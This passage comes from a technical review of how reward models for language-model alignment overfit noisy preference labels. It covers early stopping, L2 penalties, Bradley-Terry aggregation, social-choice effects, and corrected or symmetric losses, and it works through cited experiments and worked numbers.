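| Hidden-state regularization | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

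On pairs from the training distribution, the gain over no penalty was 2.7 points with 40,000 training pairs and 1.1 points with 400,000. A method that mainly reduces variance should show this pattern, because more data also reduces variance. On HHH, the gain was 8.4 points with 40,000 pairs and 6.4 points with 400,000. It shrank by only about a quarter, compared with more than half on the training distribution, so the method probably also helped on HHH by preserving useful pretrained features.

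Yang and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs and optimized policies against the resulting reward models. They scored the policies with a larger reward model that stood in for true preferences. For most of the reward models, this score fell more during optimization than it had with clean labels. With hidden-state regularization, the score rose to a high level and stayed near it. Because the experiment tests the whole pipeline, it does not show how much of this benefit came from fitting less of the label noise and how much came from judging unfamiliar responses better.

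## Measurements of overfitting in trained reward models

Reward models trained on human labels tend to overfit after the first pass through the data, but some trained on AI-generated labels have improved during a second pass. The learning rate probably explains part of the difference. When researchers corrupt labels at random, reward models still rank most responses correctly at fairly high noise rates. Apparently no one has published an experiment measuring how the best stopping time or weight decay for reward models changes with the noise rate.

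### From one epoch to three

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model for a single epoch on human rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Training for more epochs quickly overfit the model and clearly raised its validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

One of OpenAI's reward models overfit within a single epoch. Labelers had ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs, with each response in three to eight of them. OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, so the model trained on the same response up to eight times at different points in the epoch, which caused the overfitting. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch prevented this and improved both validation accuracy and validation loss.

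Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured overfitting on two datasets in which people judged responses to their own prompts. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, using low-rank adapters with 22.5 million trainable parameters. For each dataset, they trained 25 models on different subsets, each leaving out about a fifth of the users.

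| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,400 | 770 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of the responses | 21 language models | One language model |
| Validation accuracy after one epoch | 65% | 72% |
| Validation accuracy after three epochs | 63% | 69% |

Validation loss was also best after one epoch. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three epochs to study memorization. Runs longer than three epochs had substantially worse validation scores. The training loss fell abruptly at the start of each new epoch, a sign that the model had already partly memorized each label.

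### How much a prediction depends on its own label

Verhoeven and colleagues measure this with counterfactual memorization. For each pair, they average the probability the model gives the recorded choice over the 20 runs that trained on the pair, and subtract the average over the 5 runs that did not. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.3.

This is an empirical relative of the degrees of freedom. In ridge regression with nλ held fixed, the two are linked by an exact formula:

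fitted value with the label − prediction without it = Sᵢᵢ × (label − prediction without it).

Here Sᵢᵢ is the share of the noise in label i that ends up in the fitted value for i, and these shares average df/n. In the example, the recorded choice counts as a label of 1, so the prediction made without training on the pair is 0.4 too low. Training on the pair raises the prediction by 0.3, so the share is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

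The formula is only a rough guide for a fine-tuned reward model, and the measurements would overstate the share. Verhoeven and colleagues hold out whole users, who contributed an average of 41 pairs each in PRISM and 178 in Community Alignment. Many of a user's pairs share a prompt or a response, so the difference includes the influence of the user's other labels. Under the formula, memorization is high for any label that the model would not have predicted, including correct labels on unusual pairs, so high memorization does not identify a wrong label.

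To find out which pairs the models memorize, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a small network to predict each pair's score from features of the two responses and the user, then calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. In Community Alignment, the user margin, which is how much more the user liked the chosen response, contributed more to memorization than any other group of features. In PRISM it came second, behind the identity of the language models that wrote the responses. As the user margin grew, the reward model's probability for the recorded choice rose steadily on training pairs but hardly changed on held-out pairs, except at the extremes.

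Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a misallocation, arguing that a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious pairs and memorize the difficult, controversial ones. But labels on those close pairs are also the noisiest, so a model that memorized them would absorb more random noise than one that memorized clear preferences. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of training pairs with the weakest estimated preferences made the reward model less accurate. Reversing their labels helped, which suggests that many of them were wrong. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the model learned surface patterns.

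The effect of the margin may also come partly from the training setup. For PRISM, the loss contained a term based on the user margin. The structure of rankings may contribute too. If a user ranks four responses A, B, C and D, A wins three pairs and D loses three, so five of the six pairs push A up or D down. The pair of A and D, which has the largest margin, therefore gets the most support from other pairs, and holding out the user removes all of that support. Neither explanation applies to Community Alignment, where users only picked their favorite response. However, the user margin there is estimated from cases in which several users judged the same responses, and only about 2% of conversations began with a prompt supplied by the researchers.

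A second analysis found that PRISM pairs on politically charged topics tended to have middling predicted probabilities whether or not they were in the training data. Predictions for these pairs apparently remained uncertain after three epochs, which is desirable where users disagree. Verhoeven and colleagues call the results tentative. They held out each pair only five times, so the scores for individual pairs are imprecise. In a smaller check with a 3-billion-parameter model, memorization was slightly higher and predictions on held-out pairs improved little.

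### When a second epoch helps

*RewardBench 2* includes experiments with 120 reward models, some trained for two or three epochs. In most of the benchmark, a reward model scores four responses to a prompt and has to give the correct one the highest reward, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows average scores for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o labeled.

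| Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. In gradient flow theory, the result depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which here is proportional to the learning rate times the number of epochs. All nine results fall roughly on one curve when plotted against this product. With the product in millionths, the score rises from 57.2 at 1 to about 60 at 2 and 3, peaks at 63.5 at 6, then falls to 61.9 at 9, 55.6 at 20 and 49.8 at 60. The two settings with a product of 3 have the same score, although one used three epochs and the other used one.

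This agreement could be partly luck, since two runs with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. Label noise may also not be the only cause of the decline at high learning rates, because large steps can damage pretrained features. Still, the table shows that the number of epochs does not by itself determine the stopping time. A developer who finds that one epoch is best has shown this only for the learning rate and dataset they used.

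*RewardBench 2* concludes that training for more than one epoch can help. Of the eighteen models that performed best for their combination of starting model and training data, eight had trained for two epochs. The other ten presumably trained for one, because the researchers had dropped three-epoch training after the first experiments. This nearly even split shows that a second epoch is often harmless, but not that it helps on average.

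Several differences could explain why Verhoeven and colleagues found a decline after one epoch:

- **Label noise.** A single AI judge probably applies its criteria more consistently than hundreds of people with different tastes. Its labels would then contain less random noise for a second epoch to absorb, although they can have systematic errors.
- **Amount of data.** A PRISM run used about 46,000 pairs, compared with 270,000. With fewer pairs, each label has more influence on the fit.
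- **Repeated responses.** Each choice in Community Alignment produces three pairs with the same preferred response, so the model trains on that response three times per epoch.
- **The test.** Verhoeven and colleagues tested on pairs from the same datasets, where the labels record individual tastes. *RewardBench 2* mostly tests whether a model can identify a correct answer. More than half of the 3.5-point gain from a second epoch at the middle learning rate came from one of its six domains, which tests whether a response is on topic.
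- **Accuracy and loss.** A benchmark based mainly on ranking cannot show whether the second epoch made the predicted probabilities too extreme.

Adapters are a less likely explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained with adapters memorized less than fully fine-tuned ones, so adapters should have delayed overfitting. They could have made it start earlier only if the learning rate was much higher. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

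Training for many epochs can also take relatively few steps when the dataset is small. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained for eight epochs at a peak learning rate of 0.000001. One of their datasets had 8,677 training pairs, so eight epochs in batches of 64 took about 1,100 steps, fewer than one epoch on 100,000 pairs would take. They kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one.

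### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

Several groups have reversed some of the labels in a preference dataset and measured the effect on the reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found little effect on performance until 30% to 40% of labels were reversed. The predicted probabilities began moving towards one half at much lower noise rates.

Theory predicts both results, because randomly reversing labels has the same effect as careless clicks. A model that averages over enough pairs can still learn the correct order, with smaller margins, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

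*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured accuracy and margins on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. It reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained two models at each noise rate. The 86-million-parameter DeBERTa model was trained with five random seeds and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with three. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels reversed and fell to chance only at 50%, but its average margin had already halved at a noise rate of 16.3%. Gemma's margin halved at 32.6%, with an uncertainty of 3.2 percentage points.

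A model that learned the corrupted probabilities exactly would lose half its margin at a noise rate of 25% if the original margins were close to zero, and at about 15% if they were close to 3. DeBERTa's result is within this range, but Gemma's margins were larger than such a model's would be. Gemma may have fitted some of the reversed labels, which makes a model overconfident. AdamW could also be responsible, because it rescales the gradient, which partly cancels the weaker signal from noisy labels. Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem in either case.

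Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted labels on a seven-point scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the HelpSteer2 dataset for five epochs at each noise rate, keeping the regularization and learning rate fixed. In one experiment, they replaced a share of the labels with random points on the scale. A random point reverses a preference with probability 3/7 and turns it into a tie with probability 1/7.

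| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (expected) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With half of the labels replaced, the model kept three quarters of its advantage over random guessing on RewardBench (0.257 of 0.343). With 25% of the labels replaced, its score matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but was almost 4 points lower on RewardBench. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the results at 25% as matching the baseline. They trained with a single random seed, so some of the RewardBench drop may be due to chance.

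In the other experiment, they moved labels one step up or down the scale, and RewardBench scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they moved every label. They chose the direction at random for each label, so the shifts mostly cancel out, although they call this noise systematic. A single step can also turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The experiment therefore shows that the model tolerates imprecise ratings, but it gives little evidence about errors that all point the same way.

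Uniform reversals are also less realistic than the noise in the Bradley-Terry model, which affects close pairs most. Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from that model once and kept them fixed during training. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noise-free labels. The scaling trend they had found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. Their theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels but only with more comparisons, which they suggest are needed to average out the noise.

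### An L2 penalty that keeps rewards bounded

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an L2 penalty, which they applied to their model's learned thresholds instead of the network's weights. The model converts a margin into one of the seven ratings by comparing it with these thresholds. If every training pair falls between the right thresholds, scaling up all rewards and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss, just as increasing the margins does under the Bradley-Terry loss. They therefore add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss.

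Without the penalty, the rewards of chosen and rejected responses kept moving apart during training, on both training and held-out pairs. With λ = 0.1 or λ = 1, they stabilized. This is direct evidence that an L2 penalty can prevent runaway margins in a fine-tuned language model, even when it acts on only a few parameters. Ordinary weight decay on the network did not help.

They also compared the errors of this model with those of a standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. The Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs by an average margin of 3.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the wrong response. The penalized model misranked 282 pairs by an average margin of 0.5. The difference in margins is hard to interpret, because the penalty also limits the margins of correctly ranked pairs. A fairer comparison would first rescale each model's rewards to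 fit held-out labels.

### The missing experiment on stopping time and noise

None of these experiments shows how much early stopping or weight decay contributed to the robustness, because each used the same training recipe at every noise rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) also reverses a fixed share of pairs, and trains for two epochs with adapters or one with full fine-tuning. It uses learning rates five to ten times as high for its own method as for the baseline. The learning rate affects how much noise a model fits, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of training.

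The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. With clean data, average performance rose until about step 600. When all the data were noisy, it peaked near step 200 and then declined. Baygorrea and Gomes's digit classifiers also reached their best epoch earlier when more labels were wrong.

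Kernel theory roughly predicts how label noise changes the best training time for a reward model. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the signal in them, while the noise variance stays at about 0.25 if the preferences were already close to even. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/j², the best training time should then shrink to about 40% of what it was. Testing this would take only one run per noise rate, with frequent checkpoints and a clean test set.

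### What noisy validation labels can still measure

Developers usually hold out some of the labels to choose a stopping point. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the common rule of measuring the validation error after each epoch and stopping once it has not improved for several epochs. A reward model that trains for only one or two epochs needs more frequent checks, such as every tenth of an epoch.

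Held-out preference labels are as noisy as the training labels, but they can still be used to choose a good checkpoint. As with squared error, random noise in these labels adds the same expected amount to every checkpoint's loss; here that amount is the entropy of the labels. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is therefore the one whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities. If the labels contain systematic errors, a model that reproduces those errors gets a lower validation loss.

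Random noise also preserves the order of accuracies on average, but it shrinks the differences between them. If a share ε of validation labels are flipped at random, the measured accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε)a, where a is the true accuracy. With ε = 0.2, a true improvement of 2 points appears as 1.2 points, and detecting it takes almost three times as many pairs as with clean labels.

Experiments on other classification tasks support the use of noisy validation labels. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) chose the stopping epoch by accuracy on a held-out part of the noisy training set. Without early stopping, most of the standard methods it compared were significantly less accurate.

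Some stopping rules don't need validation labels, but they are harder to apply to preferences. *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?* (2019) suggests stopping when the training error equals the known share of wrong labels. For preferences, that share is uncertain. If annotators agree 72% of the time, it could be from 17% to 28%, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs. Another rule, Label Wave, tracks how many training examples receive a different prediction from one epoch to the next and stops near the first minimum. It worked well in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiments, but a run of one or two epochs is too short for it unless the developer compares checkpoints within an epoch.

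### Why accuracy and loss can peak at different times

Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, but the loss also depends on the margin between the two rewards. If labelers prefer the higher-reward response with probability 0.69, raising the margin from 0.8 to 3 increases the expected loss on that pair from 0.62 to 0.98, while the model's ranking still matches 69% of new labels. If margins grow like this while the model's ranking of other pairs is still improving, validation loss starts to rise before accuracy peaks.

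Which checkpoint is better then depends on how it will be used. For choosing the best of several responses, only the ranking matters. If the developer needs probabilities, or a reward whose size is meaningful, the loss is the better guide. A simple compromise is to multiply each checkpoint's margins by a constant that minimizes the loss on half of the validation pairs, and then compare the losses on the other half. This removes uniform overconfidence from the comparison. If the rescaled loss still rises, the model is getting worse at judging which preferences are strong or which response is better.

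### Leakage and sampling error

Long training can look better than it is if validation pairs share prompts or responses with training pairs. Suppose a user overrates response A, and the pair (A, B) is in the training set while (A, C) is in the validation set. A model that memorizes A's inflated score will predict the validation label more accurately, although it has only learned an error. All pairs from one prompt should therefore be on the same side of the split.

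Sharing annotators between the training and validation sets has a similar effect. OpenAI divided the labelers for InstructGPT into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out. A random split of pairs measures how well a model predicts the labels of people who also labeled its training data, so it can favor checkpoints that have learned those people's individual habits. If the reward model is meant to represent other people too, the validation labels should come from annotators who are absent from the training set.

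The last difficulty is sampling error. With 4,000 validation pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/4,000), or about 0.75 percentage points. Comparing two checkpoints on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs they rank differently affect the difference in accuracy. If they rank 10% of pairs differently, that difference has a standard error of about 0.5 points. A decline of 2 or 3 points, like the one Verhoeven and colleagues found, would be easy to detect, but a decline of half a point would not.

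These figures assume independent pairs. If each annotator contributed 100 pairs and the model's errors on pairs from the same annotator had a correlation of only 0.03, the variance of the accuracy would be about four times as large and its standard error would rise to 1.5 points. A validation set of the same size would be more reliable with more annotators and fewer pairs from each.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints also produces an optimistic score, because the top score is partly due to chance. A developer should report the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on a separate test set. When several checkpoints are within one standard error of the best, the earliest is a reasonable choice because it has had the least time to fit noise in the training labels.

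## Label errors that neither method removes

Early stopping and the ridge penalty limit how much a reward model varies around the average label. Neither corrects the average, so even a perfectly tuned model learns any bias that annotators share.

Suppose the labels contain a true component θⱼ and a systematic error bⱼ along eigenvector j. With squared-error loss, the fit keeps hⱼ(θⱼ + bⱼ) on average, so the filter shrinks both by the same factor. Random noise adds hⱼ²σ²/n to the squared error, and this term falls as the number of labels n grows. A systematic error in a strong pattern, where hⱼ is close to 1, adds about bⱼ² regardless of n.

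In the running example with 1,000 labels and λ = 0.01, a label error of 0.1 along the first eigenvector adds about 0.01 to the squared error, more than five times the 0.0018 from all the random noise. Halving that 0.01 would require λ = 0.41, which would also remove 29% of the true function's component along the first eigenvector and 62% of its component along the second.

### Random flips

In the simplest case, every label flips with the same probability ε, as with careless clicks. The probability p that a label favors response A then becomes

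ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If labels are flipped at random with probability ε = 0.2, a preference probability of p = 0.9 becomes 0.74, and the margin in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The preferred response stays the same, but large margins shrink by a larger fraction than small ones.

| True p | True margin | p after flips | Margin after flips | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
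| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 29% |

No pair can have a margin above 1.39 after these flips, because even a unanimous preference yields only 80% of the labels.

The shrunken margins no longer add up, so the Bradley-Terry model can't fit them exactly. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, the flips reduce both margins to 1.05 and A's margin over C to 1.34. With unlimited labels and all three pairs compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards put A 0.82 above B and B 0.82 above C. Under the fitted model, A beats B 69% of the time, compared with 74% in the labels, and beats C 84% of the time, compared with 79% in the labels.

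Regularization makes this error worse. Label flips multiply the distance of p from one half by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here, so undoing them requires multiplying that distance by 1.67. Early stopping and the ridge penalty instead multiply each component of the fit by a filter factor that never exceeds 1, which pulls predictions further towards one half.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Real mistakes are more common on some pairs than others. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, use two error rates for each pair. If a careful judgment would favor A with probability p, the recorded label favors A with probability

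q = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p),

where ε₀ is the chance that a judgment for A turns into a label for B, and ε₁ is the chance of the opposite error. Training on unlimited labels gives the pair a margin of ln(q/(1 − q)) instead of ln(p/(1 − p)).

If the two error rates are equal and below one half, the labels preserve the preference order on every pair, even when the rate varies from pair to pair. Unequal rates can reverse a preference even when both are below one half. Suppose hurried annotators mislabel a preference for the short answer as one for the long answer 40% of the time, and make the opposite error 5% of the time. A short answer that 70% would prefer on careful reading then gets only 43.5% of the labels. At these rates, the labels reverse the preference on every pair where between 50% and 82% of careful readers prefer the short answer.

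An L2 penalty limits the damage when only a few labels are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can flip a fixed number of labels. It covers models that are linear in their parameters before the logistic function, where each flip shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the parameters. The penalty increases the loss's curvature, so the same shift moves the parameters less. But the penalty also adds bias, which reduces the benefit. A fixed number of wrong labels matters less as a dataset grows, whereas hurried annotators mislabel a constant share of it.

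### One reward for two groups

When annotators disagree about what is good, a flip rate doesn't describe the problem, because nobody has made a mistake. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the label probabilities and the model's predictions. (The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart.) The average weights each pair by how often people compare it. With enough data, a single reward model therefore converges to the closest Bradley-Terry approximation of the mixed labels, which may still not match them closely.

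One simulation used preferences that no reward function can reproduce. Raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 lowered the average error in predicted probabilities from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, so more data would not remove most of the remaining difference.

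Two groups are enough to produce a wrong ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a direct answer first, a qualified answer second and a refusal last. The other 40% consider the direct answer harmful, so they rank the qualified answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 1.55 for the qualified answer, 1.24 for the direct answer and 0 for the refusal.

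| Pair | Share of labels for the first response | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct against qualified | 60% | 42% |
| Direct against refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Qualified against refusal | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks the qualified answer highest, although most annotators prefer the direct one to both alternatives. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain this with the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the other candidates. The qualified answer scores 0.7, the direct answer 0.6 and the refusal 0.2.

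Their proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, so a response's average predicted chance of winning equals its average share of the labels. That predicted chance rises with the response's reward, so a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Borda count favors responses that few people object to, and Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

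With unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons and a separate reward for every response, neither early stopping nor L2 regularization changes the Borda ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a loss with an L2 penalty of any strength λ. The penalty adds λr to the derivative of the loss. Like the rest of the derivative, this term increases with the reward r, so the penalty brings the rewards closer together without reordering them. A similar argument covers gradient flow from zero. Whenever two rewards are equal, the responses have the same predicted chance of winning, so the reward of the one with the higher Borda score grows faster and stays ahead. A neural network shares parameters between responses, so it may deviate from the Borda order in either direction.

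The winner also depends on how the developer prepares the data. If the candidates include no refusals, the direct answer wins 60% to 40%. It also wins if the developer replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, because the reward model then learns to rank responses by how many others they beat by majority, which is the Copeland rule.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favor answers that omit it. This slightly improves the answers for the majority but seriously harms the students who depend on the grant. Least-squares regression on numerical utilities would instead recover the average utility across users,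 so a large loss to a few could outweigh a small gain to many.

### Why stopping early can keep a bias and lose finer distinctions

Regularization shrinks weak patterns most, so it can produce a preference that is not in the labels. Suppose that, in the running example, length lies along the first eigenvector and has an effect of 0.5, while correctness lies along the twentieth and has an effect of 1. On pairs where the longer answer is wrong, the average label then favors the correct answer.

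At t = 126, the stopping time with the lowest worst-case error in this example, gradient flow has learned all of the length bias but only 27% of the correctness effect, so the model favors the long, wrong answer by 0.5 to 0.27. Ridge regression with the best λ also favors the wrong answer, by 0.5 to 0.33. Under gradient flow, correctness outweighs length only after t = 277, when the variance from random noise is about one and a half times its value at t = 126.

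Verhoeven and colleagues compared reward models' predictions for pairs inside and outside the training set, and their results fit this account. The models predicted the label on unseen pairs more easily when the preferred response was the longer or more complex one. When the preferred response was the simpler one, the models tended to predict the label correctly only after training on that pair. In PRISM, the most strongly memorized pairs included some in which the preferred response was a single word. Similarly, the models generalized to pairs in which people preferred the response that complied with the request, but had to memorize pairs in which people preferred a refusal.

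In kernel regression theory, the exceptions lie along weak patterns that take longer to fit. But Verhoeven and colleagues measured associations after three epochs and did not compare stopping times. Some of the exceptions may be noisy labels or one user's taste, in which case a model should not generalize from them. Apparently no experiment has tracked length bias in a reward model while varying the stopping time or the L2 penalty, so the claim that early stopping preserves shortcuts is still an inference from the theory.

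*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment. The method rewrites each preferred response with simple rules that neutralize formatting, wordiness and tone while keeping the content. If the rewrite changes the model's margin a lot, or reverses its preference, the pair gets less weight in the next training step, down to a minimum of 0.1.

Without reweighting, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the human preferences in HelpSteer3 scored 41.3% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. That is below the 50% expected from guessing. Reweighting raised the score to 50.0%, no better than guessing, and left the score on the easy part almost unchanged (91.3% before, 91.1% after). It also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the hard part from 49.8% to 54.4%.

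Reweighting helped only when the researchers updated the weights throughout training, which raised the overall RM-Bench score from 69.0 to 73.1. Computing the weights once before training lowered the score to 66.4, and computing them once after a short warm-up lowered it to 67.7. The set of pairs on which the model relies on style evidently keeps changing after the warm-up. These results do not show whether the overall preference for style appears first, as the filter factors predict.

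### What each remedy has to know

Correcting the average takes information that the labels alone do not supply. The remedies differ in what they assume.

| Remedy | What it does | What it must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Trains towards a probability below 1 | No noise rate, only a strength to choose |
| Label flipping | Reverses labels that several trained models reject | The models are right more often than those labels |
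| Iterative data smoothing | Moves labels towards the model's own predictions | Frequently compared pairs have correct averages |
| Corrected loss | Cancels the expected effect of flips | The flip rate, pair by pair if it varies |
| Symmetric loss | Keeps the same optimum despite flips | Flip rates below one half, and a reward that fits every clean label |
| Partial optimal transport | Leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses | The share of labels to keep |
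| Counterfactual reweighting | Gives less weight to pairs whose margin depends on style | Which features should not matter |
| Repeated annotation | Combines several labels per pair | Annotators' errors are independent |
| Annotator-specific models | Fit several rewards | Who gave each label, or what predicts their group |

### Smoothing and flipping labels

Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the chosen response with 1 − α. If a share q of the labels favors A, the average target becomes α + (1 − 2α)q, the same as if a share α of the labels were flipped at random, but without the extra randomness. With 20% of labels flipped and α = 0.2, the flips lower an original probability of 0.9 to 0.74, and smoothing lowers it further to 0.64. Together they shrink the margin from 2.20 to 0.59.

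Smoothing therefore counteracts overconfidence, much like an L2 penalty, but adds to the bias from flips. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives the best amount of smoothing for two-class classification. If clean labels need no smoothing, the best α for flipped labels is −ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.2 this is −0.33, which turns 0.74 back into 0.9. In the paper's experiments on several standard datasets, the best amount of smoothing was positive at low noise rates and negative at high ones.

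*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* used label smoothing and label flipping on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their margins. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average margin contradicted the label, even though the models had trained on that label. To check the margins, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

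This helps explain why flipping the labels that the models' scores most strongly contradicted worked. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, smoothing improved accuracy by keeping the model from relying on surface patterns. However, ten models trained on the same pairs learn the same biases. If all ten score long answers too highly, their combined scores will lead to flipping correct labels that favor short ones, and GPT-4's judgments may match those flips if it has a similar bias.

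Iterative data smoothing, Zhu and colleagues' method, uses one model instead of ten. In each epoch, the model trains on the current labels, and the labels then move towards its predictions. In their three-response example, a pair with 1,000 comparisons dominates training, so the model learns its win rate before the labels move far. The pair with a single comparison hardly affects the model, so the predicted win rate for that pair stays near one half. The pair's label therefore moves towards one half and no longer pushes the margin to infinity.

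Zhu and colleagues prove that the method learns the true probabilities of pairs with enough comparisons and ignores rare pairs. It also improved reward training in their experiments with neural networks. But it mainly reduces variance, so if flips have lowered the frequent pair's probability from 0.9 to 0.74, the model learns 0.74. When the model learns a length preference early, the updated labels probably reinforce it.

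### Losses that correct for flips

If the flip rate is known, a developer can cancel its effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss L(A) for a label in favor of A with

((1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)) / (1 − 2ε),

where L(B) is the loss that a label for B would have given. With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33L(A) − 0.33L(B). If the intended label was A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the L(B) terms cancel, leaving exactly L(A). The correction is label smoothing with the negative α of Wei and colleagues, up to a constant factor. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) gives the version for any number of classes, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix of error rates.

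The correction reduces bias but increases variance. With d parameters and n labels, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in the learned parameters by a multiple of √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε). The number of labels needed therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in Im and Li's guarantee for short training. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments with movie reviews and HH-RLHF, the corrected loss was more robust to added label flips than both ordinary training and label smoothing.

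A flexible model needs early stopping or an L2 penalty even more with the corrected loss than with the ordinary loss. On a pair with a single label, the corrected loss has no lower limit, because the −0.33L(B) term keeps falling as the margin grows. The gradient's magnitude never drops below 0.33, so in the one-pair example of gradient flow, the margin exceeds 33 at t = 100, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary loss. Most preference pairs occur only once in the training data. For examples that occur only a few times, *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) concludes that a model that memorizes corrected labels can do worse than one that memorizes the noisy labels, and that label smoothing is safer.

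The flip rate ε is also hard to estimate. If two annotators agree on 72% of pairs, ε could be anywhere from 0 (if they disagree only on close calls) to 17% (if every pair has an obvious winner). Assuming 17% when there are no flips would turn a true probability of 0.69 into 0.79. A true probability of 0.9 would become 1.1, which no finite margin can match. Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning ε by cross-validation, but if the held-out labels are equally noisy, a model that reproduces the noisy probabilities gets the lowest loss. Choosing ε that way would require a cleaner validation set.

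Training with a symmetric loss doesn't require knowing the flip rate. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use 1 − tanh(αm), where m is the margin in favor of the labeled choice and α here sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The losses for the two possible labels add up to 2, so random flips at rate ε turn the expected loss L into (1 − 2ε)L + 2ε, which is minimized by the same reward function. In the limit of large α, they extend this result to flip rates that vary between pairs but stay below one half, assuming that some reward function orders every clean pair correctly.

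However, the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. If 69% of annotators prefer A, the expected loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the optimum is the same as if all annotators preferred A. Muslimani and colleagues' method matched or outperformed the logistic loss on three simulated control tasks, and its rewards captured distinct driving styles better in a racing game. They did not test it on language models.

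### Reweighting and leaving out pairs

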